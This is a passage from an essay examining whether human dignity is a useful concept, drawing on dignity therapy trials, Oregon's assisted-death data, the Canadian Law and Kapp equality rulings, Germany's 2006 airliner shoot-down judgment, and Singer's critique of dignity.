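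His team tested the therapy in *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2011), a trial in Canada, the United States and Australia. The researchers randomly assigned 441 terminally ill patients to dignity therapy, to ordinary palliative care, or to as many conversations with a nurse about their illness and symptoms as the therapy had sessions. Of these patients, 326 finished the trial, and most of the others died or became too ill to continue.

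The three groups did not differ on the standard scales of distress, which included the Patient Dignity Inventory. But when asked afterwards whether the treatment had helped, patients who had received dignity therapy were more likely to say that it had improved their quality of life, helped their families and increased their sense of dignity. Their average rating on the dignity question was 3.52 on a five-point scale, against 3.09 and 3.11 in the other groups. One 56-year-old woman said the therapy had shown her that "I am not the cancer, I am still in here".

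The researchers explained the mismatch by saying that most patients had not been very distressed at the start, so their scores had little room to improve. That is plausible, because when interviewers asked directly about loss of dignity, the average answer was close to zero in every group, before and after treatment. But the patients also knew which treatment they had received, and someone who has just been given an account of her life to leave to her children may be generous when asked whether it helped.

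Later researchers tried to address these problems. Seiler, Amann and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, admitted only patients who were already anxious or depressed. In about seven years of recruiting in Zurich, they enrolled 68 patients, roughly half as many as planned, and they combined two versions of the therapy to get a clearer result. Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging Mortality*, ran a larger trial with 579 cancer patients at six American clinics, which all began with usual care and switched to dignity therapy at different times. Their main measure was the Dignity Impact Scale, a seven-question scale scored from 7 to 35. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Dignity therapy, psycho-spiritual well-being and quality of life in the terminally ill*, pooled nine earlier trials.

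| Study | Patients | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* | 326 | Patients' own later judgments of their dignity, their quality of life and the help to their families | Scales of dignity-related distress, depression, anxiety, desire for death and quality of life |
| Zheng and colleagues | 871 | Anxiety and depression | Sense of dignity, hope, spiritual well-being and quality of life |
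| Wilkie and colleagues | 579 | Dignity Impact Scale, by about 1.8 points more than usual care | Preparation for death, sense of a completed life, peaceful awareness of the prognosis, and treatment preferences |
| Seiler and colleagues | 68 | Quality of life | Anxiety and depression, which stayed level but rose in the comparison group |

The 1.8-point estimate is the best evidence that the therapy improves patients' sense of dignity, and statisticians would call the effect small to moderate. But the two groups finished with almost the same average score, 26.2 with the therapy and 26.3 without it. The therapy group had started lower, so the estimate depends on a statistical adjustment for that difference. The staff who asked the questions also knew which patients had received the therapy.

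Reviews of the research disagree too. *Efficacy of spiritual interventions in palliative care* (Austin, 2024) examined 27 earlier reviews and found that dignity therapy may improve spiritual and emotional well-being. But a summary of *Psychotherapy for patients in palliative and hospice care* by CAPC, an American palliative care organisation, reports that trials of dignity therapy almost uniformly found no significant effect. A newer meta-analysis, *Evaluating the effectiveness of selected existential therapies for death anxiety* (Harahap, Renidayati and colleagues, 2026), covers dignity therapy and three other treatments, but it is about fear of death, which a person can have without losing her dignity.

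None of this shows whether dignity is a useful concept. Nobody would conclude that "pain" is meaningless because a painkiller failed in a trial, or learn why pain is bad because one worked.

### Oregon's figures

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets terminally ill adults take a lethal drug that a doctor has prescribed. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 400 people died this way in 2025, and loss of dignity was a concern for 260 of them, or 65%. Since the state began to collect this information in 2003, it has been a concern for 2,446 of 3,562 people, or 68.7%. Two concerns were more common in 2025, at 89% each: loss of autonomy and being less able to do the things that make life enjoyable. Inadequate pain control, or worry about it, was a concern for 37%.

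These figures come from doctors' reports and not directly from patients, which is the weakness that first troubled Chochinov. A doctor can report several concerns for the same patient, and the state counts "don't know" as a no. The patients are also unusual, since deaths under the law made up only about 1% of all deaths in Oregon. The 65% therefore doesn't conflict with the 7.5% in Winnipeg, where few patients may have wanted to hasten their deaths.

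The figures do bear on the charge that dignity is just another name for autonomy. Doctors reported loss of autonomy as a concern for 356 patients and loss of dignity for 260, so at least 96 patients had the first concern recorded but not the second. The doctors evidently didn't treat the words as synonyms. But a defender of dignity needs patients for whom doctors reported loss of dignity but not loss of autonomy. There could have been anywhere from none to 44 of these, since the published totals don't show how the two answers overlapped.

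### What a scale can measure

The studies partly answer the complaint that dignity is vague. Patients in Winnipeg rated their dignity without a philosopher's definition, and low ratings went with particular troubles, such as needing help to wash or use the toilet. They probably would not have answered so consistently if the word meant nothing to them.

Pols, Pasveer and Willems (2017), in *The particularity of dignity*, found something similar when they asked five doctors and six nurses in the Netherlands to describe cases in which dignity had been at stake. The people involved in a case often knew well enough what dignity meant there, but struggled to achieve it when they could not change the situation or when two values conflicted. One hospice nurse said that colleagues who hear a patient moan will rush off for pain medication, although the patient may be worrying about who will look after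 the cat.

This shows that people use the word fairly consistently for an experience, but not that everyone has an inherent worth. A questionnaire about how close people feel to God could get the same answers month after month without showing that God exists. By definition, inherent dignity is the same for everybody and nobody can lose it, so a scale on which patients get different scores must be measuring something else. If inherent dignity exists, the sixteen patients in Winnipeg who felt they were losing their dignity had as much of it as anyone else.

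The researchers measure something closer to Killmister's definition. Seiler and colleagues cite a description of dignity in health care as a state in which patients can live by their own values and standards. The measurements also have the same gap as her account, because the trials in Winnipeg, Zurich and the American clinics excluded people with serious cognitive impairment, who could not have answered the questions. Nobody can use such a questionnaire to find out whether the woman with dementia on the trolley has lost any dignity.

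Impact Ethics' *What Is Dignity and Does Bioethics Need to Talk About It?* (2015) tries to draw a conclusion about worth from the patients' reports. It argues that when staff attend to a patient's sense of dignity, they show that she is an equal member of the moral community. They may well do so, but the argument assumes that she is an equal, which Chochinov's data can't establish.

### Barclay's social equals

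Linda Barclay makes more limited use of what patients say. In *Dignitarian medical ethics* (Barclay, 2017), she argues that philosophers should learn from the experiences patients describe in nursing and palliative care research. She concludes that people have dignity when others treat them as equals in status. According to BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’*, she agrees with Macklin that intrinsic dignity (here called inherent dignity) is a useless concept. In her account, people confer dignity on one another by following ordinary social norms, and they can withhold it.

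*A case for dignity* (Barclay, 2018) gives two examples. Mary has advanced dementia and hates wearing clothes, so her carers let her wander around the nursing home in only a nappy. Steve has profound cognitive and physical disabilities. He loves to feed himself but makes a mess, so his family puts newspaper and a bowl of food on the floor. Neither suffers from the arrangement, both seem to get what they want, and the people around them are kind. Barclay thinks most people would still say Mary and Steve are not being treated with dignity.

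A defender of dignity has to answer the redundancy charge with cases like these, in which no rival principle seems to be violated. Barclay's explanation is that adults who are one another's equals do not eat from bowls on the floor. The same explanation covers less dramatic cases, such as a carer who talks to an old man in a sing-song voice. She also thinks patients put photographs of their healthier selves by the bed to remind the staff that they are equals.

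Barclay draws on Waldron's idea that everyone now holds a high rank, but she emphasises how often people fail to treat each other that way. She also gives a practical reason to care about status, which is that staff who regularly treat patients as inferiors may find it easier to neglect or abuse them. People with cognitive impairments are in the most danger. This reason doesn't depend on inherent worth, but it makes the bowl on the floor wrong because it might lead to mistreatment, and Steve's family may be devoted to him and never mistreat him. To explain why they still owe him equal status, Barclay needs an account of what makes him their equal, which inherent dignity was supposed to provide.

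Barclay says the greatest threats to dignity come from other people, not from our own bodies, but the 2011 trial gives this claim only limited support where patients are concerned. "Not being treated with respect" was among the least troublesome of the inventory's 25 items, while being unable to continue usual routines was near the top of the list. Barclay could fairly answer that these patients had good palliative care, and that the worst treatment falls on people whom the researchers had to exclude.

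Pengbo Liu made two objections to Barclay's account in 2018. The first is that failing to treat someone as a social equal does not obviously mean failing to respect their dignity. Suppose a nurse calls a retired bishop "my lord" and calls the man in the next bed Mr Jones. She treats the bishop as higher in rank, but if she is equally careful and polite with both men, it is hard to see what indignity Mr Jones has suffered. Barclay could reply that she means equality in the things that matter, not in titles, but she would then have to say which things matter.

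Liu's second objection is that she does not say enough about what treating someone as an equal requires. This is often unclear, and Liu thinks the account needs a more principled and substantial description. A doctor who calls a woman of ninety by her first name may be treating her as a friend or as a child. Social norms don't always settle the matter, because they vary from one ward to the next and some are relics of inequality. The complaint about vagueness therefore now applies to the word "equal".

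Barclay does not claim that her account can settle every case. She accepts that dressing Mary might cause her anguish and that Steve might lose one of his few pleasures if he had to eat at a table. She thinks dignity does not always outweigh such harms, and that only the people who care most for Mary and Steve can judge when it does. If Mary screams every morning when they put a dress on her, they may decide to stop.

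## Can courts decide cases with it?

Mary's carers can do what seems best one day and change their minds the next, but judges must give reasons, apply the same reasons to the next case, and let people know roughly what the law allows. Canada's Supreme Court tried to use dignity this way in 1999 and gave up in 2008. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has relied on dignity since the 1950s, most famously in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners.

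### A widow's pension

Nancy Law was 30, with no disability or dependent children, when her husband died, so the Canada Pension Plan refused her a survivor's pension. For people in her position, the plan paid the full rate only if they were at least 45 when their spouse died. It deducted 1/120 for every month below that age, so someone widowed at 40 received half, and someone widowed before 35 received nothing until retirement age. Law argued that this was age discrimination, which section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids.

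Canadian judges had disagreed for ten years about how to recognise discrimination. In *Law v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada tried to unite them around three questions. Does the law treat the claimant differently from other people because of a personal characteristic? Does section 15 of the Charter list that characteristic, as it does race, sex and age, or is it similar to those listed? And does the different treatment discriminate in a substantive sense? To answer the last question, a court had to decide whether the law injured the claimant's human dignity.

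The judges defined the term. "Human dignity means that an individual or group feels self-respect and self-worth," they wrote, and they added that a law harms it by marginalising, ignoring or devaluing people. Anyone can say that a law has hurt their self-respect, so the court also required an objective check. It asked how a reasonable person in the claimant's situation, who knew all the relevant facts, would feel about the law. Four considerations were supposed to help:

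- whether the claimant's group was already at a disadvantage
- whether the law's distinction matched people's real needs and abilities
- whether the law was meant to help a group that was worse off
- how important the affected interest was

Law easily satisfied the first two questions, because the plan plainly treated her differently because of her age, but she lost on dignity. The judges admitted that the plan put younger spouses at a disadvantage, but said its purpose was to give older people long-term security. They accepted without statistical proof that finding and keeping a job gets harder with age. They thought a reasonable person under 45 would see the age limits as a sign that younger people can retrain, have longer to adapt and are more likely to remarry.

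Law had called this a stereotype. She pointed out that the minister who introduced the pension in 1964 had told Parliament young widows rarely had difficulty finding work, "and of course many of them remarry". The court called such assumptions "informed statistical generalizations" and held that Parliament could rely on them here, even though they would not be true of every widow.

The outcome may well have been fair, since a pension plan has to ration its money somehow. But the case depended on whether age is a good enough guide to long-term need, and the judges could have asked that without mentioning dignity. Asking it as part of a dignity test also put the burden on Law rather than the government. Section 1 of the Charter requires the government to justify any limit on a right. If Law had needed to show only that the plan disadvantaged her because of her age, the government would have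 had to defend its age limits. Instead she had to show that the limits were demeaning, and when she failed, the government did not have to justify them.

### Why Canada dropped the test

The court came back to the problem in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The government had given three Aboriginal bands the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours in August 1998. Commercial fishers, most of them not Aboriginal, fished anyway in protest. When the authorities charged them, they argued that the licence discriminated against them by race. They lost because section 15 expressly allows programmes that aim to improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

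The judges also admitted in this case that their dignity test had gone wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada called human dignity "an abstract and subjective notion" that could become "confusing and difficult to apply" even with the four considerations, and said it had proved "an additional burden on equality claimants". A footnote cites many academic critics. The Library of Parliament (2013) later wrote that the court had acknowledged that parts of the test had become a barrier for disadvantaged groups.

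One source of confusion was the 1999 judgment's definition of dignity as self-respect. People can lose their self-respect, so it is not the same as inherent dignity. A woman who despises a racist law may keep her self-respect, but the law still discriminates against her. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court asked the better question of whether a law promotes the view that someone is less worthy of recognition as a human being. The answer depends on the standing the law gives a person, whatever she feels. The judges switched between these two ideas, so part of their trouble was ambiguity, which no list of considerations could have resolved.

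The test also allowed opposite answers on the same facts. The Women's Court of Canada, a project in which lawyers and academics rewrite Supreme Court rulings on equality, decided Nancy Law's case again and found in her favour while keeping the idea of dignity. It complained that the Supreme Court's concept "lacks precision" and might become "a cover for judicial timidity". The judgment's author explained in York University's *The Women's Court of Canada* (2009) that she thought the widespread condemnation of the dignity test had been too hasty, and wanted to give the idea more content. Her judgment supports dignity by showing that the concept did not force the Supreme Court to reject the claim, but it counts against the test, which was meant to tell judges which way to decide.

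*Kapp* replaced the dignity question with a plainer one, whether the law creates a disadvantage "by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping". Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. According to ABlawg (2010), a Canadian law blog, the ruling left little or nothing of the 1999 test. A comment published by York University welcomed the change, but noted that the court had not formally overruled the earlier case and called the court's new guidance vague as well.

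The test that replaced dignity didn't last either. By *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the court no longer required claimants to prove prejudice or stereotyping. The legal scholars Koshan and Watson Hamilton count three approaches to section 15, introduced in 1989, 1999 and 2008, each requiring new kinds of evidence. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the idea of discrimination itself. Judges who ask about stereotypes instead of dignity still have to decide whether a rule about young widows is an insult or a sensible generalisation.

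In the same passage of *Kapp*, the court still called dignity an essential value behind the right to equality and the "lodestar" of every right in the Charter. It had only stopped requiring claimants to prove an injury to their dignity.

### Shooting down an airliner

On 5 January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed. The German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this.

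Six people who flew often challenged the law. According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), they were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain. They won on two separate grounds, human dignity and the division of powers. On the second ground, the Basic Law did not let the federal government use military weapons at home against a disaster of this kind.

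In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the right to life alone was not enough to invalidate section 14(3), because the Basic Law allows a statute to limit that right. This is why the police may sometimes shoot a gunman. The judges therefore relied on Article 1, which protects dignity and permits no limits. They held that a statute may allow the state to take life, but not in a way that disregards the dignity of the person it kills.

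The court decided what disregards dignity by using a rule that German lawyers had developed in the 1950s from Kant's humanity formula. Under this rule, the state must not turn a person into "a mere object of the state". In the court's fuller wording, the state must not treat people in a way that calls into question their status as subjects, meaning beings who direct their own lives and have their own rights.

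The judges then reasoned that passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless and that the hijackers are already using them as objects. If the air force shoots the plane down, the state also treats them as objects, because it kills them "as a means to save others" and decides by itself whether they will live. The passengers are victims of a crime and have as much claim to the state's protection as anyone on the ground.

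The court answered several arguments from the law's supporters. Some said that anyone who boards a plane nowadays accepts the risk of the air force shooting it down. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others said that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The judges thought this openly denied that the passengers were human beings.

A more serious reply was that the passengers would die in a few minutes anyway. The court held that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. This follows from dignity being inherent. If a shorter future meant weaker protection, doctors could take the organs of a patient with an hour to live. The judges added that people on the ground usually cannot be sure the passengers are doomed. The passengers might overpower the hijackers, or the hijackers might change their minds.

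The judges considered the people on the ground by asking what the state's duty to protect life requires, and never compared their number with the number on the plane. They agreed that the state has this duty and normally has a wide choice of how to carry it out, but it may use only means that the constitution allows. Killing the passengers was not one of them, however many lives it would save. In practice, then, calling dignity inviolable means that a minister may not decide whether to kill the passengers by adding up lives, even if the plane is heading for a full stadium rather than a farmhouse.

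The court did not decide whether citizens may have to give up their lives to save the state from destruction, as some lawyers believe. The judges said they did not need to, because section 14(3) was about crimes and accidents, not attacks meant to bring down the whole legal order.

If only attackers are on board, the court held that shooting down the plane does not violate their dignity, though they have dignity too. They chose to attack and can save themselves by turning away, so holding them to the consequences of that choice treats them as subjects. They must also bear the risk that the authorities have misunderstood them, since they created the situation and can easily clear it up. The court still required proportionality, and warned against firing where the wreckage was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. So the rule against treating people as objects does not forbid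 all killing. It would forbid the state to shoot down a plane carrying innocent passengers and permit it to shoot down one carrying only attackers, even if both were on the same course with the same number of people on board, and the reasons for the difference are easy to follow.

### Objections to the ruling

The phrase "as a means" is a weak point in the judgment. A kidnapper uses a hostage as a means because his plan depends on having her, but the air force's plan would work just as well if the passenger seats were empty. Many philosophers would say that the passengers' deaths are a foreseen side effect of stopping the plane, which may still be wrong, but not in the way Kant described. A defender of the ruling can rely instead on the court's other phrase, that the state decides "unilaterally" about the lives of people who have done nothing. That describes the case better, but it also applies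 to a minister who sends ambulances to one flooded town and not another.

The court had conceded in 1970 that its rule could give only general guidance, since people are often mere objects of the law. Tax inspectors collect tax whether or not taxpayers agree with the rates, and a health officer may confine someone with a dangerous infection for other people's benefit. In its 2006 judgment, the court therefore said that courts must decide in each case whether treatment makes someone an object. Critics can argue that judges first decide that the treatment is intolerable and then call it objectification.

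Another difficulty concerns the people on the ground. Article 1 requires the state both to respect and to protect human dignity, so someone sitting in a stadium could complain that the state fails to protect hers if it stands by while a plane hits her. Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), finds it astonishing that the court said so little about this, since a better case for clarifying the duty to protect is hard to imagine. He still welcomes the court's reluctance and hopes it will downgrade the duty further.

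The court's ranking of the two duties can be defended, because a state can always refrain from killing innocent people but cannot always rescue everyone. The duty to respect can therefore be absolute, whereas an absolute duty to protect would be impossible to fulfil whenever the state could save only one of two people. This shows that an absolute ban on killing innocent people is coherent, but not that it should hold when the alternative is tens of thousands of deaths.

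The argument from consent also has a stronger version. Nobody agrees to die by buying a ticket, but everyone spends more time on the ground than in hijacked planes. If the power to shoot reduced each person's overall risk of being killed, everyone would have a selfish reason to want it, including people who fly. The judges did not discuss this version, but their best answer to it would have been factual. Lepsius notes that planes lose radio contact all the time, that fighters need about half an hour to reach their target, and that an aircraft can cross the whole of Germany in an hour. A minister would have to decide quickly with very little information, so ministers using the power might kill more innocent people by mistake than they saved.

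This leaves some doubt about how far the ruling depended on dignity. The court said it was inconceivable to authorise the killing of innocent people in such a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The uncertainties would be irrelevant under an absolute ban, but if they matter, a better informed minister might have a better case. The rest of the judgment reads as though the ban is absolute, since the judges first rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed and only later mentioned any doubt about whether it was true.

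Lepsius mainly criticizes the court's method. He argues that the judges decided more than they had to, because they could have stopped once they found that the federal government lacked the power. He also observes that German courts apply dignity flexibly to new subjects, but that once they find a violation, nothing can justify it, which leaves parliament no room to act. He therefore thinks courts should keep dignity as a last resort.

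Later events suggest that the judges were right to go further than they had to. Parliament can amend the Basic Law to give the federal government new powers, but Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. In 2012 the court's two divisions, sitting together, relaxed the ban on using military weapons inside Germany in catastrophic situations. The ruling on dignity survived, and it is now the main reason a German minister still may not order the air force to fire on a plane full of passengers. Germany later had to address a similar choice between lives in its rules for automated cars.

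### The audience votes

The lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach turned the dilemma into a courtroom play, *Terror*, which opened in October 2015. A hijacker is flying an airliner with 164 people on board towards a Munich stadium that holds 70,000. A fighter pilot, Major Lars Koch, disobeys orders and shoots it down. He is tried for murder, and the audience decides the verdict.

Theatre audiences have usually acquitted Koch, with about six in ten people voting not guilty. In October 2016 German television showed a film of the play and invited viewers to vote, and about 87% of those who voted chose acquittal. The prosecutor in the play explains the 2006 judgment at length, so most of these people had heard the court's argument and still voted to acquit.

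The votes are weaker evidence against the court than they seem. Television viewers chose whether to take part, and von Schirach decided how many lives were at stake. The audience also answered a different question from the court's. The constitutional judges decided whether a statute may authorise such killings in advance, and they expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who went ahead without authority. German criminal law distinguishes acts that were right from acts that were wrong but excusable, so a juror could believe that no law should permit what Koch did and still not want to send him to prison for life.

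Even so, it is hard to believe that 87% of viewers were drawing that distinction. Many probably thought that saving 70,000 people mattered more than saving 164. That weakens the claim that the inviolability of dignity is obvious, or that it merely sums up what people already think, since most people seem to accept it only until the numbers become large enough. A defender can answer that a constitution exists partly to restrain majorities, and that the people on the plane will always be outnumbered. That is a good reason to give the decision to judges, but the judges still need an argument that the passengers' protection should not depend on the numbers.

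### What judges share

One German case and one Canadian case are too few to show how courts generally use dignity. McCrudden surveyed its use across many legal systems in 2008 and found a minimum core with three parts. First, every human being has intrinsic worth just by being human. Second, other people must recognise and respect this worth, which rules out some ways of treating people. Third, the state exists for the sake of the individual, not the reverse.

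This core is minimal, but some governments have rejected every part of it. It rules out slavery and any law that ranks citizens by race. The German judgment used all three parts: the passengers have worth whatever their situation, killing them is inconsistent with that worth, and the state may not sacrifice their lives for its own purposes.

McCrudden found that courts disagree about what dignity requires beyond the core. Abortion is the clearest example. In 1975 Germany's Constitutional Court relied on dignity together with the right to life when it held that a law permitting abortion in early pregnancy violated the constitution. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), justices of the US Supreme Court named dignity among their reasons for protecting a woman's right to choose abortion. Both courts could accept McCrudden's core, but they disagreed about whether a fetus is one of the human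 beings it covers and about what a state may demand of a pregnant woman.

McCrudden concluded that dignity gives judges no shared principle for deciding such cases. He thought it increases their discretion, which is part of its appeal to them, and lets them fit human rights to local circumstances while using a universal word. But he did not want courts to abandon it, and thought it plays an important part in how judges interpret human rights.

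His survey probably makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because constitutional courts mostly hear cases that lower courts and legislatures could not settle. For example, no democratic parliament has recently tried to bring back branding as a punishment, so there are no recent judgments in which courts from five countries agree that branding violates dignity. Litigated cases therefore involve disputed applications of dignity much more often than agreed ones.

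Courts sometimes agree on points that the core leaves open. In 1977 the German court held that prisoners serving life sentences must keep a real chance of release. In *R. v. Bissonnette* (2022), a man who had shot six people dead in a Quebec City mosque faced up to 150 years in prison before he could apply for parole, because a law let judges add together the waiting periods for each murder. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck the law down, partly because respect for human dignity required leaving open the possibility of rehabilitation. The agreement has limits, however, since American courts routinely uphold sentences of life without parole.

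A few months before their unanimous ruling on a mass murderer, the same Canadian judges split five to four in *Ward v. Quebec*, a case about a comedian who had mocked a young singer with a disability. Quebec's own human rights charter gives everyone a right to the safeguard of their dignity, and the split led the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice (2023) to devote a three-day conference to what that right means. These two cases suggest that the judges agree about dignity when the state proposes to imprison someone with no prospect of release, but not when a private person tells a cruel joke.

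### Why a vague standard can still guide people

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Standards are vague, but they are common in law and people can follow them. A driver in fog knows she should slow down, even though nobody has told her the correct speed. Jeremy Waldron, who treats dignity as a rank that everyone holds, argues that a standard guides people by making them think about their situation, which they don't have to do with a rule.

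One of his main examples is the ban on "inhuman or degrading treatment" in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The phrase is at least as vague as "human dignity", and courts often use one to explain the other. It also has clear central cases. A guard who makes a prisoner crawl and bark like a dog does not need a definition to know that this is degrading.

Judgments then narrow the uncertain area. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that an Isle of Man court had imposed a degrading punishment when it sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch. It said that a person could be degraded in his own eyes even if nobody else was watching. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), it ruled by 14 votes to 3 that police officers in Brussels had violated Article 3 by slapping two brothers in the face, once each. By working out what a vague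 phrase required, the judges settled for police in Europe whether one slap counts.

A legislature could instead list the forbidden acts, but Waldron objects that a sharp line shows people how close they can come to it. That is harmless in tax law, where citizens have every right to arrange their affairs so that they owe as little as possible, but not in the treatment of prisoners. In 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain that accompanies organ failure or death. The advice was more precise than the ordinary word "torture", and it showed interrogators how much they could do. Waldron, who attacked this advice in *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), thinks that an official has no legitimate interest in knowing exactly how far he may go in hurting a prisoner, and that uncertainty should make him keep well away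 from the limit.

A vague standard protects people only if the doubt counts against the state. When the standard limits what officials may do to people in their power, doubt makes officials cautious, which benefits those people. In Canada the doubt counted against Nancy Law, who had to prove her case under an uncertain standard before the government had to explain anything. It also counted against Wackenheim. Who has to satisfy the test therefore explains more of the difference between the German success and the Canadian failure than the vagueness of "dignity" does. The German court also had a more definite question to answer, because whether the state is treating someone as an object does not depend on how that person feels.

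The defence does not excuse every vague law either. Citizens who face prison have a strong claim to know in advance what is forbidden, so criminal codes define theft rather than simply prohibiting unworthy dealings with property. Waldron's argument applies to officials who already hold someone in a cell, or propose to fire on a plane, and who could choose to do nothing.

Deciding cases with dignity also depends on conditions that the word itself cannot provide. Someone must be able to bring a complaint. Judges must be independent of the official being sued, publish their reasons, and treat earlier rulings as a guide to later ones. Lawyers must pass the results on to police stations and hospitals, and governments must obey when they lose. Germany's 1919 constitution promised an economic order that would secure a dignified life for all. Nobody formally repealed the constitution after 1933,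 but by then no court was willing or able to hold the government to it.

Even good courts take time. The officer in Brussels slapped the younger brother in December 2003, when the boy was 17. The final judgment came in September 2015, and until then the Belgian government argued that a single slap was not serious enough to count.

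## Who loses protection when a sharper principle takes its place?

The argument over a slap lasted twelve years, so a legislature might prefer to replace "dignity" in its laws with something more exact. Critics have proposed several alternatives, four of which are definite enough to compare: informed consent, Peter Singer's equal consideration of interests, T. M. Scanlon's requirement that we be able to justify our acts to each person, and Andrea Sangiovanni's ban on treating others as inferior.

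If a sharper principle replaced dignity, people who now rely on dignity could lose protection in two ways. The new principle might not cover them, as a rule that protected only people who can refuse would leave out newborns. Or it might cover them but allow what dignity forbids when the benefit to others is large enough. Either loss can happen alone, since a principle could cover every creature that feels pain and still let us sacrifice any of them, and a principle that forbade all sacrifice could cover only competent adults.

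### What consent covers

Informed consent often protects competent adults as well as the principle of dignity does, and sometimes better. If nobody may override a patient's refusal to join a drug trial, she can't be enrolled, however many lives the trial would save. Under a consent rule, Wackenheim, who had agreed to let customers throw him, would have kept his job and lost only a protection he didn't want.

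Infants and adults with profound cognitive disabilities cannot consent. Somebody else has to decide for them, as the parents at Willowbrook did, and a rule of consent is no guide to what that person should choose. Macklin's respect for persons includes a duty to protect people who cannot consent, which is separate from the requirement of consent.

### Singer on fine phrases

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1974) argued in *All Animals Are Equal* that the basic principle of equality extends to animals. He began with a satire of Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 defence of the rights of women. The philosopher Thomas Taylor had published it anonymously as *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, suggesting that if her arguments worked for women, they would also work for dogs and horses, which he considered absurd.

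Singer extended equal consideration to animals, which means giving similar interests the same weight, whether they belong to a human or a pig. It does not require giving pigs the same rights as humans, such as the vote. Humans differ in intelligence, in kindness and even in how much pain they can feel, so Singer argued that "all humans are equal" must be a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. If greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, he asked, how can it entitle humans to use animals? The only boundary he accepted was the capacity to suffer or to enjoy life. A stone has no interests that a schoolboy could harm by kicking it along the road, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented.

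Singer thought philosophers used "the intrinsic dignity of the human individual" to hide a species bias they could not defend. "Fine phrases," he wrote, "are the last resource of those who have run out of arguments." In his view, they wanted a moral gulf between humans and animals but could find no concrete difference that justified it without also dividing humans from one another. He asked why Hitler and Stalin should have a worth that no elephant or chimpanzee can achieve. Replying that all humans have intrinsic dignity doesn't answer the question, because we still need to know which characteristic gives dignity to all humans and only to them.

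Cochrane asked much the same question 36 years later, and it is a good one. It counts most heavily against the claim that *only* humans have this worth, but a defender of human dignity can give up that claim, since nothing in the Universal Declaration requires anyone to think that elephants lack dignity. The claim that *all* humans have it is easier to defend against Singer, because his own principle of equality does not depend on people having any ability in equal amounts. If equality can be a rule about how to treat people, perhaps dignity can be one too. *Dignity, Autonomy and Integrity of Self* (Taraborrelli, 2018) describes a similar reading of Kant by Oliver Sensen, in which reason commands us to respect people, and dignity is the standing they have as a result. Singer could answer that his rule covers all beings with interests, whereas a rule that covers all humans and only humans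 needs a reason for that limit.

Animals gain most from Singer's principle. He argued that eating meat sacrifices their most important interests to our taste for a particular dish. To test whether an animal experiment was justified, he asked whether the scientist would be willing to use an orphaned human infant of no greater awareness. If not, he argued, using the animal is simple discrimination. He expected that scientists who got rid of this bias would perform only a tiny fraction of their experiments.

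But a scientist can pass the test by sparing the animal or by being willing to use the infant. Singer's principle gives the infant's pain full weight, but it protects her less well against a painless death. In a footnote he mentions the view that killing is wrong partly because most humans have desires about their future, and points out that anyone who holds it must accept that killing an infant is not wrong in itself. The principle does not protect the man who had been unconscious for three years at all, since Singer wrote that when a being cannot suffer or enjoy anything, "there is nothing to be taken into account".

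The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "philosophical blowback" for the effect on disabled people of tying moral status to mental attributes. Most of the philosophers who did so were arguing about animals or fetuses. But if they were right, it may be acceptable to treat people with cognitive disabilities in ways that would be unacceptable for anyone else.

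### Putting a price on dignity

Equal consideration does not by itself allow one person's interests to be sacrificed for other people's gain. Singer notes that philosophers as different as R. M. Hare and John Rawls accept some version of it. Rawls, however, rejected adding up gains and losses across people. Equal consideration allows such sacrifices when it is combined with this adding up, as it is by Singer and other utilitarians.

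Some people hope to combine aggregation with dignity by treating a violation as one very large cost. Let L be the badness of one death, and let D be the extra badness of violating someone's dignity. Killing one person to save *n* others then costs L + D, and refusing to kill costs *n*L. Someone who minimises the total will kill when

*n*L > L + D, which is the same as *n* > 1 + D/L.

If D is zero, as it would be for a strict utilitarian, killing one person to save two is justified. If D is ten times L, *n* must be more than 11, so the person is safe while 11 lives are at stake and loses all protection at 12. If D is a thousand times L, the person loses protection at 1,002.

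Large populations make even a high limit easy to reach. Suppose D is ten times L and the killing has only a 1% chance of saving the others. The limit rises to 1,101 people, about the size of a small village. In von Schirach's play, the 164 passengers would have died anyway, so only the violations of their dignity count against shooting, while 70,000 deaths in the stadium count in favor. Someone who weighs dignity against lives would shoot unless violating one passenger's dignity were about 427 times as bad as a death.

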